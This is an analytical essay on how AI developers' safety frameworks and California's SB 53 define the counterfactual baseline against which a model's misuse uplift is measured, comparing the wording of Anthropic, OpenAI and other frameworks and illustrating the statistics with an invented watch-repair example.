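# What Attackers Could Already Do: Counterfactual Baselines in AI Uplift Thresholds

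## What an uplift threshold compares, and how the baseline changes the answer

An uplift threshold is a comparative test in an AI developer's safety policy. A model crosses it when people who might misuse the model can do significantly more with it than without it. People without the newest model still have search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and, by now, a range of other AI models. The tools, information and help that an assessor assumes they already have make up the *baseline*. Two assessors who agree on everything a model can do can still disagree on whether it crosses the threshold if they start from different baselines.

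These tests are part of frontier safety frameworks, in which developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models explain how they will identify and respond to severe risks. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies. More than a dozen other companies have followed. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they differ in how they define risk tiers and how often they test for them.

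A framework needs some observable sign that a model has become dangerous enough to require action. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of what the model can do. An estimate of the risk itself, such as the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, would be ideal, but no one knows how to produce one reliably. Most developers have chosen a middle option, the *capability threshold*, which is a described level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or further assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that this has become the most common kind of threshold in biology.

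The biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) will serve as the example. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with what such a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI then has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the associated risk far enough for release. This if-then structure lets a developer commit itself to safeguards before any model needs them, without paying for them before that point. (The wording dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.)

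A threshold in the framework does not have to measure uplift. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI explains that threshold without a baseline, describing only a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. To apply the High threshold for biology, however, evaluators must first decide who the novice is, what the novice already has, what counts as success, and how much additional help is "meaningful".

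Developers have no common standard for how much uplift is enough to cross a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every biological threshold in its members' frameworks describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each company must judge for itself what the word requires. The Forum also treats a crossed threshold mainly as a reason to assess further or add safeguards, since a person with better information may still lack a laboratory or the materials.

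### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

*Uplift* is the increase in what a person can achieve with a model over what the same person could achieve without it. If the outcome is a plain success or failure, it can take the form of a difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success | actor, baseline, model) − P(success | actor, baseline)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the chance that a certain kind of person succeeds with the baseline resources and the model. The second is the chance that the same kind of person succeeds with the baseline resources alone. Actor and baseline are the same in both terms, so only the model should differ. In an *uplift study*, researchers try to make this comparison by giving one group of people the baseline resources and the model, and a *control group* the baseline resources alone.

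Researchers also divide the two quantities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose as their main measure

U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is the performance of people working with conventional tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. They like the ratio because it has no units, so that one can compare a study that measured accuracy with another that measured speed. (This works less well for subjective scores. If a judge marks out of ten, starting from one, then going from 2 to 4 is a doubling. Relabel the same scale to start from zero and it becomes a tripling.)

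For probabilities, the ratio U and the difference can each be calculated from the other once H is known, because the difference equals H × (U − 1). The two measures can still rank models in opposite orders when success is rare. Suppose one model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 1%, and another raises the rate on an easier task from 40% to 60%. The first model has the higher ratio (10 versus 1.5), but the second has the larger difference (20 percentage points versus 0.9), which amounts to 200 additional successes per thousand attempts, compared with nine for the first.

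Which of these should worry a developer more depends on how much harm a success causes. Nine additional successes at a task that could kill thousands of people would be a catastrophe, and a rule that requires a gain of five percentage points would miss it. But a rule based only on the ratio would treat a rise from one in a billion to ten in a billion as seriously as a rise from 1% to 10%.

Rare success also makes the ratio hard to estimate. In a control group of 25 people who each have a 4% chance of success, one succeeds on average, but there is a 36% chance that none does. The estimated ratio is then infinite if anybody succeeds with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues want assessors to treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do before, and to give it the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right if the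 actor really could not do the task without the model, but less obviously so if nobody in a small control group happened to succeed, and they themselves complain that existing uplift studies have too few participants. The difference between the two success rates is also noisy, but a control group that shows 0% instead of the true 4% inflates it by only four percentage points.

The baseline success rate limits how high both measures can go. The difference cannot exceed 100% minus that rate, and the ratio cannot exceed one divided by it. If people already succeed 40% of the time, even a model that made them succeed every time would produce a ratio of only 2.5. So a more generous baseline leaves less room for any model to show uplift. For all these reasons, a study is most informative when it reports both success rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

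### One model, two baselines

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its new model helps beginners repair a stopped mechanical watch. The task is a harmless stand-in, and all the numbers are invented. Beginners succeed 4% of the time with the tools of 2021, 10% with the best AI model already available, and 12% with the new model. The developer has decided to add safeguards if the gain is five percentage points or more.

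| Baseline | Success with baseline alone | Success with the new model | Difference | Ratio | Five-point trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3 | Fires |
| Best model already available | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 | Does not fire |

The first row uses a *frozen baseline*, which is fixed at a past date. The second uses a *current-tools baseline*, which includes whatever is available on the day of the assessment, possibly including other AI models. The table assumes that the older model adds nothing for someone who has the new one, so beginners reach 12% in both rows. If the two models helped with different parts of the repair, a beginner with both might do better than 12%, and the second row would show a larger gain.

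The new model is the same in both rows. The eight points in the first row are the six that the older model had already added plus the two that the new one adds. The first row therefore measures how far beginners have come since 2021, and the second measures how much further this release would take them.

There is a good argument for the second row. If the developer withholds the new model, beginners fall back to 10% rather than 4%, because they still have the older model. Safeguards on the new model can therefore prevent at most two points' worth of repairs, and a developer who counts eight is including six that it has no power over. The frozen baseline would also set off the trigger even for a new model that took beginners only to 10%, which they can already reach, because 10% is six points above the 2021 level.

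The argument for the first row is that the rate will be 12% once the new model is out, and the two-point figure hides this. Under a current-tools baseline, a rise from 10% to 12% looks the same as a rise from zero to 2%. The older model may also have been released because it added equally little to the one before it, in which case nobody ever assessed the full rise from 4% to 12%.

The case for the second row is stronger if the older model is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, because its developer cannot take it back. If the older model is a commercial service that could still be switched off or better guarded, the 10% is partly a result of choices that could be reversed.

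The size of the study the developer would need also depends on the baseline. With a 5% significance level and a 95% chance of detecting a real effect (the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend), the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 300 people per group to tell 12% from 4%, and about 6,400 per group to tell 12% from 10%. A small study with a current-tools baseline would thus probably find "no significant difference" even if the two-point difference were real. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating that result as evidence of safety and recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

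The developer should also fix the baseline in advance, because choosing it after seeing the 12% is in effect choosing the result. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* cites a similar rule from outside AI, the Norwegian standard NS 5814, which requires an organisation to set its criteria for acceptable risk before it conducts the analysis.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Uplift concerns a person's chance of success. Risk also depends on how many people try and on how much harm each success does. A crude version is

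expected harm = number of attempts × P(success) × harm per success

*Absolute risk* is the total risk from all sources once the model is available. *Marginal risk* is the part that the model adds relative to a stated baseline. In the watch example, with a thousand beginners and each repaired watch standing in for one unit of harm, the absolute risk after release is 120. The marginal risk is 80 compared with the tools of 2021 and 20 compared with the best existing model. Because the marginal figure depends on the baseline, it means very little unless the baseline is stated.

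Developers nevertheless tend to work with marginal risk, mainly for a practical reason. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence from which to estimate absolute probabilities. Nuclear engineers can start from historical failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Estimating the absolute risk of such attacks would require figures for how many people want to carry one out, how many would try, and how many would die. A comparison lets the assessor leave most of this out. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are the same with and without the model, they cancel out of the ratio between the two risks and only scale the difference. A developer can then learn something from an experiment in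 which a few hundred volunteers attempt a harmless task.

The same reasoning applies outside misuse. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system but cannot check either against true outcomes, because these arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become known. It proposes estimating the difference between the two systems instead. The baseline is easier to identify here than in the attacker's case, because the organisation knows exactly which process the AI would replace.

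The cancellation holds only if the new model doesn't change how many people attempt the task, but a model that makes a task easier may well lead more people to try it. If the new model raised the success rate to 12% and also doubled the number of beginners who tried, there would be 240 repaired watches, a result that could not be predicted from either row of the table. An uplift study recruits its participants and assigns them the task, so it cannot detect this effect.

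### From French railways to AI frameworks

Judging a new hazard against an existing one is older than AI policy. Williams and colleagues point to nuclear energy and to European transport regulation, where the principle is known as GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), and originated in the rail industry in France. *Classification of Risk Acceptability and Risk Tolerability Factors in Occupational Health and Safety* (Tchiehe and Gauthier, 2017) explains that under GAMAB any new system should be at least as safe as the one before it. "Globally" refers to the system as a whole, which Haugen and Rausand read as allowing a new line to distribute its risks differently from an old one.

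French law now has a similar rule, GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". A 2017 decree requires the overall safety of any new guided transport system, such as a metro or tramway, to be at least equivalent to the existing level, taking account of progress in good practice. Making this comparison takes a lot of work. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide to the rule from STRMTG, the state's technical service for such systems, requires an operator who argues from an existing system to show that it has a good operating record, identify every way the new system differs from it, and get the state's inspectors to accept it as the reference. The operator also may not offset a higher risk of derailments or collisions with a lower risk of hitting individual pedestrians.

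The guide does not let the builder of a new tramway count the road deaths it prevents by drawing people out of cars, which are less safe than trams. STRMTG, the French authority, argues that counting them would inevitably level down the safety of future systems, because almost any tramway looks safe next to the road. The exclusion is odd on a strictly counterfactual view, since many of those passengers would otherwise be on the road. People who object to including poorly guarded AI models in a baseline make much the same argument as STRMTG.

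The rule is still in use, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) applies it to automated road transport. The French reference level follows good practice, so it should get stricter over time. A current-tools baseline for AI misuse instead follows whatever attackers can get hold of, so each capable new model that becomes available makes the next one look less significant.

In AI the idea took hold during the argument over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. Their complaint was that much of the debate skipped the comparison. Researchers had shown, for example, that an open language model could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the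 same information was already on the internet. They set out six steps for a proper analysis:

1. Identify the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk. Applying the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. These judgements concerned the models of early 2024, the generation of Llama 2, and the first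 does not apply to a system like Astra. Their method, which has held up better than the findings, also allows more than one baseline, including hypothetical ones. An analyst could compare the open release of a model with the status quo, or with release of the same model behind a company's controls.

The first frameworks appeared a few months before that paper, so they were not based on it, but most frameworks now make the same comparison. By May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had described a biological threshold that its members broadly shared: whether a model gives people with little scientific training significant help in acquiring, making or using a biological weapon, "compared to other available resources". Kapoor and colleagues used marginal risk to ask whether the evidence justified alarm about a whole class of models, whereas companies use it in their frameworks to decide whether they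 must add safeguards to a particular model.

The terms for these comparisons are not yet standard. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments", which implies that only a comparison with today's tools is marginal. Williams and colleagues call any difference from a baseline marginal, including a difference from the models of 2023. Their usage is clearer, because a comparison with a fixed baseline also measures a difference. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, instead distinguish a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed the published frameworks and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which of the two they meant.

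## What the frameworks name as the comparison

A baseline is complete only if it specifies whether other AI models count, what date it applies to, and how much access, money and time the novice has. Few developers specify all three in their frameworks, and some specify none.

Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) both referred to textbooks and search engines. Anthropic had changed its wording by version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and changed it again by version 3.4 (2026). OpenAI now states its comparison in two documents, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by February 2025.

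The table covers biological weapons, where developers are most explicit about the comparison. Words in quotation marks are the company's own.

| Framework | Comparison | Does AI count? | As of | Access, money and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | "search engines or textbooks" | No | No date | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Beta (December 2023) | "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)" | Not stated, but neither example is AI | No date | Not stated |
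| Amazon (February 2025) | Other publicly available research or tools | Not stated | No date | Not stated |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes | Time of assessment | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | None; the model can "significantly assist" | Not stated | No date | A low-resourced actor |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "baseline of tools available in 2021" | Only what existed in 2021 | 2021 | Unlimited access to the tools; money and time not stated |
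| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | "2023-level online resources" | Unclear | 2023 | Funding and up to one year |
| OpenAI, governance framework, Tier 2 (May 2026) | "baseline of tools available in 2021" | Only what existed in 2021 | 2021 | As in version 2 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), known kinds of weapon | None | Not stated | No date | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), new kinds of weapon | "the best AI models as of 2023" | Yes, up to 2023 | 2023 | Millions of dollars and scientifically trained staff |

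### Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic reserved its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, mainly for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with non-AI baselines, such as search engines and textbooks. This excludes AI from the baseline, but Anthropic did not specify a date for the baseline, and search engines have changed since. The largest now put an AI-written answer above the links, so anyone who applied the search engine example literally in 2026 would include some AI in the baseline.

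By May 2025 the comparison was much more detailed. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) concerned significant help for people with a basic scientific or technical background. To assess it, Anthropic would compare what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed these attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

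The 2023 baseline is ambiguous because GPT-4 and Claude 2 were both online that year, and Anthropic did not say whether they were among the "online resources". It explained in a footnote that it wanted to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023" to understand how much risk the current generations of frontier models were creating. This suggests that the two models count, since they were part of that world. But if the "current generations" began with GPT-4, a baseline that included GPT-4 would leave out part of the risk Anthropic wanted to measure. In the same footnote, Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice and said that the note was meant to clarify the concept.

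The funding and the year apply on both sides of the comparison. Someone can use them to take courses, buy equipment and repeat failed steps, with or without a model. This raises the success rate without the model, but it also gives the model more opportunities to help. So it is hard to predict whether a longer period would shrink or enlarge the measured uplift. Anthropic did not say how much funding it meant.

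In version 2.2, Anthropic put the comparison only in an appendix, not in the main table. The wording of the threshold also differs between the two. In the main table the model helps people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while in the appendix it helps them with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. If both are taken literally, a model that helped only with production would cross the threshold in the appendix but not the one in the table.

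Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept nearly all the wording of the old main table, added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and dropped the appendix that had supplied the comparison. Anthropic does not mention this in the changelog, which describes version 3.0, of February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons.

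Some might say the omission means little, because Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections and plans to maintain or improve on them.

On that view, the company no longer needs a threshold to decide when to start applying protections, but it would still need a baseline to decide whether a weaker model could do without them. Anthropic also recommends its thresholds to the whole industry, and other developers may not have such protections in place. Its recommended standard is a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, which is another comparison without a baseline.

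Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon is more explicit about AI in the baseline than that of any other developer in the table except Microsoft. Since a revision in May 2026, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, there might be hundreds of these world-leading specialists, and "otherwise" might mean a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

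Anthropic considers whether a model can replace a particular, scarce kind of specialist. Roughly, a team with the model and no specialist has to do as well as the same team would with the specialist and the AI of 2023. A model could double the team's chance of success and still fall well short of that. This standard has the advantage that a specialist is easier to picture than a "significant" increase. In version 2.2, the nearest equivalent was a model that could raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme, and Anthropic gave no date for that comparison.

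The 2023 footnote also solves a problem in the main text, where Anthropic describes scarce expertise as "currently" the primary barrier to such weapons. If a model released in 2027 removed that barrier, expertise would no longer be the primary barrier, and on a literal reading no later model could cross the threshold, however capable. Because the footnote sets the comparison at 2023, later models would still cross it.

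Anthropic uses a historical comparison for AI research too. In version 2.2, one threshold was two years of AI training progress in a single year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that pace at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year. In version 3.4, the company looks for a doubling of the rate of progress relative to both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions.

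In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress stayed constant but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A strictly counterfactual test would count the threshold as crossed, because the AI tools would be making a large difference. Anthropic's reason is that this threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace is some evidence that it has not started. The same argument would not work for weapons, where the worry is what people can do with the model.

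### OpenAI

In the weapons table of OpenAI's first framework, the "Low" level was for a model about as useful as existing textbooks and search engines. One way for a model to reach "High" was to give anyone with basic training in a relevant field "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a threat. The table had no baseline year, and OpenAI left readers to infer that the improvement was over the same textbooks and search engines.

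For cyberattacks, a model reached OpenAI's "Medium" level if it made attackers more productive on key tasks by some threshold, such as a more than twofold saving of time. OpenAI did not say which tools attackers would otherwise be using. In explaining the "High" level, it set aside weaker abilities to find software flaws because attackers could already buy the results cheaply on exploit markets. This is implicitly a current-tools baseline, and it includes what attackers can buy as well as what is free.

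According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. OpenAI added the comparison with 2021 in the second version, in April 2025, so the baseline was already about four years old when OpenAI chose it. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, although GPT-3, an earlier and much weaker language model, did. "Unlimited access" is generous about tools, but OpenAI does not say whether the novice also has money, a laboratory or a year to spend, or whether a knowledgeable friend counts as a tool.

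OpenAI also refers to 2021 at an earlier stage, when it decides which categories of risk to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm be "net new", meaning that people cannot "currently" cause it (at that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of attacker) using existing tools and resources without frontier AI. OpenAI gives "available as of 2021" as an example of what it means by existing tools.

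The criterion therefore contains two comparison dates, 2021 and today, which give the same result as long as little besides AI has changed. They could give different results if some ordinary piece of laboratory equipment had become much cheaper in 2024. A harm that the cheaper equipment made feasible would be net new compared with 2021, but not compared with today.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline year. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. If an earlier model has already removed a bottleneck, that bottleneck may no longer count as "existing", and an assessor who reads the word literally could conclude that no later model reaches the threshold. It seems more natural to read the examples as descriptions of what a model can do, in which case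 the threshold doesn't depend on a baseline. OpenAI could have made this clear by leaving out the word "existing".

OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against 2024. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". One way to reach "Critical" is for AI to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The same table therefore has a 2021 baseline for biology, a 2024 baseline for AI self-improvement and no baseline year for cybersecurity.

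OpenAI may have a good reason for some of this, since it knows how fast its own researchers worked in 2024 but has no such record for novices attempting to make weapons. The 2024 baseline also includes the AI tools those researchers were using, whereas the 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT and every later chatbot. OpenAI does not explain the difference. For nuclear and radiological threats, which it keeps only as a research category, it asks whether a model could "meaningfully counterfactually enable" them but does not specify the counterfactual.

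The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the 2021 wording for novices as the second of three capability tiers. OpenAI's first tier covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no date for the comparison, so the two tiers can overlap. A model that helps a novice only as much as a good search engine does in 2026 belongs in Tier 1. If that search engine helps a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did, the model also belongs in Tier 2.

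The examples for Tier 2 add another comparison, again without a date. They describe help that resembles a conversation with an expert and that a non-specialist would find difficult to get from the open internet or manuals. An assessor could resolve the overlap by always choosing the higher tier, consistent with OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. But putting the same year in both tiers would be simpler.

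The two OpenAI documents also use the same sentence about novices for harms of different sizes. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A novice with the tools of 2021 would presumably have been more likely to cause the smaller harm, so the baseline success rate depends on which document the assessor uses.

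The 2021 wording may not survive the revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models. It did not mention the baseline. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The comparison with 2021 was probably still in use on 17 November, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that day, still sorts its assessments by Tracked Categories and by High and Critical levels, as in the 2025 version of the framework.

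### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Amazon's framework sets its weapons threshold at material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, enough to let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. It uses the same comparison for cyberattacks, which makes it more consistent than OpenAI's. But publicly available tools could include downloadable AI models or only things like internet search, and the wording fits both readings. If the models count, the baseline rises with every capable open-weight release; otherwise it rises much more slowly.

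When Microsoft assesses a model, it considers the uplift over currently available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models. It makes this comparison in a broader risk assessment after the capability tests, so the comparison is not part of the threshold description itself. A model could therefore score as dangerous in the tests, and Microsoft could still conclude that it adds little to what people can already download.

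Meta's first framework also looked for net new harms, and OpenAI credits Meta with informing its own criteria. Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. That standard is very hard to meet if the baseline includes other AI models. If two developers released equally dangerous models a week apart, neither model would be unique after the second release, though both would be if the baseline excluded other AI models. The choice of baseline therefore decides whether the highest level can ever apply to a developer that isn't in the lead.

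Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named no comparison. A model met its biological threshold if it could "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. An increase has to be measured against a baseline, so the assessor has to supply one. DeepMind was more precise about the amount for cyberattacks, requiring at least a tenfold reduction in cost or resources, but it did not say whose costs or in which year.

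The Frontier Model Forum summarizes its members' shared comparison as "other available resources". This is accurate only because the phrase doesn't specify a date, so it can cover both a company that means resources available in 2021 and one that means resources available today.

### "Significant", "meaningful" and "material"

The adjectives do not define the amount of uplift or whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. They also do not specify whether uplift must raise the chance of completing a whole weapon or only improve performance on some of the steps, or whether it must hold for the average novice or only for the most able 1% of novices. A developer could defend several combinations of these interpretations without misusing the word "significant".

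The frameworks also don't rank their adjectives for uplift in a consistent order. In OpenAI's governance framework, the lowest cyber tier includes models that may provide "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. Amazon uses "material" for uplift that crosses its critical threshold. The two companies may be describing quite different amounts of help, but readers can't tell from the adjective.

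Developers give numbers only for things they can count. OpenAI's twofold saving of time and DeepMind's tenfold saving of resources are about cyberattacks, and Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up are about AI research. No developer in the table gives a number for biological uplift. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. This is a reasonable precaution, since a public list could help attackers, but outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic applied the word "significantly" in the same way to two successive models.

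The burden of proof can matter more than the adjective used to define a threshold, such as "significant". Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI describes a similar practice. Vague wording tends to favour caution under such a rule, because a developer can't easily rule out a "significant" effect that nobody has defined. If the developer instead waited for proof that the threshold had been crossed, the same vagueness would favour release.

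### The baseline in California's law

California has put a baseline into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, but the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model).

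The law's treatment of AI is the opposite of Microsoft's. A developer cannot use the exclusion by showing that an open-weight model already gives out the same information, because that model is itself a foundation model. The exclusion has no date, so anything a person publishes on an ordinary website tomorrow becomes part of the baseline tomorrow. The baseline therefore moves with human publications but leaves out AI models, which makes it neither a frozen baseline nor a current-tools baseline that includes AI.

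The exclusion also covers only information. A model that corrects a novice's mistakes, or carries out part of the work, provides help that no web page offers. Even for information, "substantially similar form" is open to interpretation. Facts scattered over forty technical papers are public, but a single clear explanation of them arguably has a different form. The definition does not mention how much time or skill a person would need to find the public version.

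The definition also does not address text that an AI model wrote and a person then posted online. The website is a source other than a foundation model, but the information came from one. If such pages count, a developer could eventually point to AI-written text all over the internet as a reason to disregard what its own model produces. Excluding them would require somebody to work out who or what wrote each page, which is already difficult. This gap will matter more as AI writes more of the web.

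These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same piece of information. Suppose a person first published it online in 2024. A new model that repeats it provides something a novice could not have had in 2021, so it may count as uplift under OpenAI's threshold, but the risk from that information falls outside California's definition. If the only other source is instead an open-weight model released in 2025, the information may still count as uplift under OpenAI's threshold. The risk is no longer excluded from California's definition, and Microsoft could count the information as already available.

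Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal obligations. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. OpenAI, by contrast, presents the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Act and repeats the 2021 comparison there. This sets a stricter baseline for public information than California requires, at least for information published since 2021.

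## Which resources an attacker can be assumed to have

Most of these comparisons depend on the word "available", which can mean that a resource exists, that a particular person can obtain it, or that this person can use it well. Suppose the maker of the stopped watch has written an excellent service manual. If only authorised dealers receive it, the beginner cannot obtain it. If a copy is online, the beginner may still be unable to follow it, because the maker wrote it for watchmakers. An assessor who includes the manual in the baseline merely because it exists will overestimate what beginners can do on their own, and may therefore underestimate what a new model adds.

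Even if the information is all on the internet, a novice may not be able to find it and follow it.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts a similar distinction into mathematical form. Suppose a developer withholds a model. Each actor then waits some random time for an adequate substitute, whether by building one, stealing one, buying access through a middleman or downloading another developer's model. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, then after t years

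P(actor has a substitute) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If the developer had released the model at the start, the actor's expected capability t years later would be higher by q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that actor. With Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, release adds about 39% of q after one year. For an opportunist with almost no other route to a substitute, it adds nearly all of q. Commey also allows for a delay between a model's publication and an actor's being able to use it effectively. The real waiting times are unknown, so the formula is more useful for showing that the baseline differs between actors than for calculating it.

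To decide what an actor can obtain and use, an assessor needs a description of the actor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang looked for such descriptions in the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

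### Search engines, textbooks and papers

Published sources supply facts and explanations, and apart from paywalls almost anyone can obtain them. To use them well, a reader has to know what to ask, decide which source is right when two conflict, and adapt a general account to a particular problem. Some practical laboratory knowledge is also hard to find in print. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes the Virology Capability Test, a set of 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. Its designers looked for knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work but is hard to find through web searches.

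Zhang cites a study from March 2026 in which novices with several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only ordinary internet search. The second group had access to search but often could not use it to find the correct answers.

An expert gets more out of a library than a novice does, because the expert recognises the relevant paper and can fill in the steps it leaves out. But the expert also needs the library less. A textbook may therefore raise the success rate most for someone with just enough training to follow it, and only a little for a complete novice or a leading specialist.

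### Human advisers

A human adviser can look at an attacker's failed attempt and explain what went wrong, which a textbook cannot do. But it is hard to find someone who knows enough and is willing to help. An attacker who asks a biologist for help with a weapon risks being refused or reported to the police, and one who hides the purpose will get less relevant advice.

Help is much easier to find in cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. Newcomers learn from other members, and they value the company and the sense of identity as much as the knowledge. Sellers of hard-to-use tools found that customers needed support, and eventually began to sell the finished service instead. A novice in cybercrime starts with human help that a novice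 in biology would struggle to get, so the two should have different baselines.

### Ordinary and criminal software

Ordinary software, such as programming tools and security scanners, is cheap and legal but takes some skill to use. Criminal software and services require much less skill, but the buyer has to pay for them, find a seller and trust that the product works.

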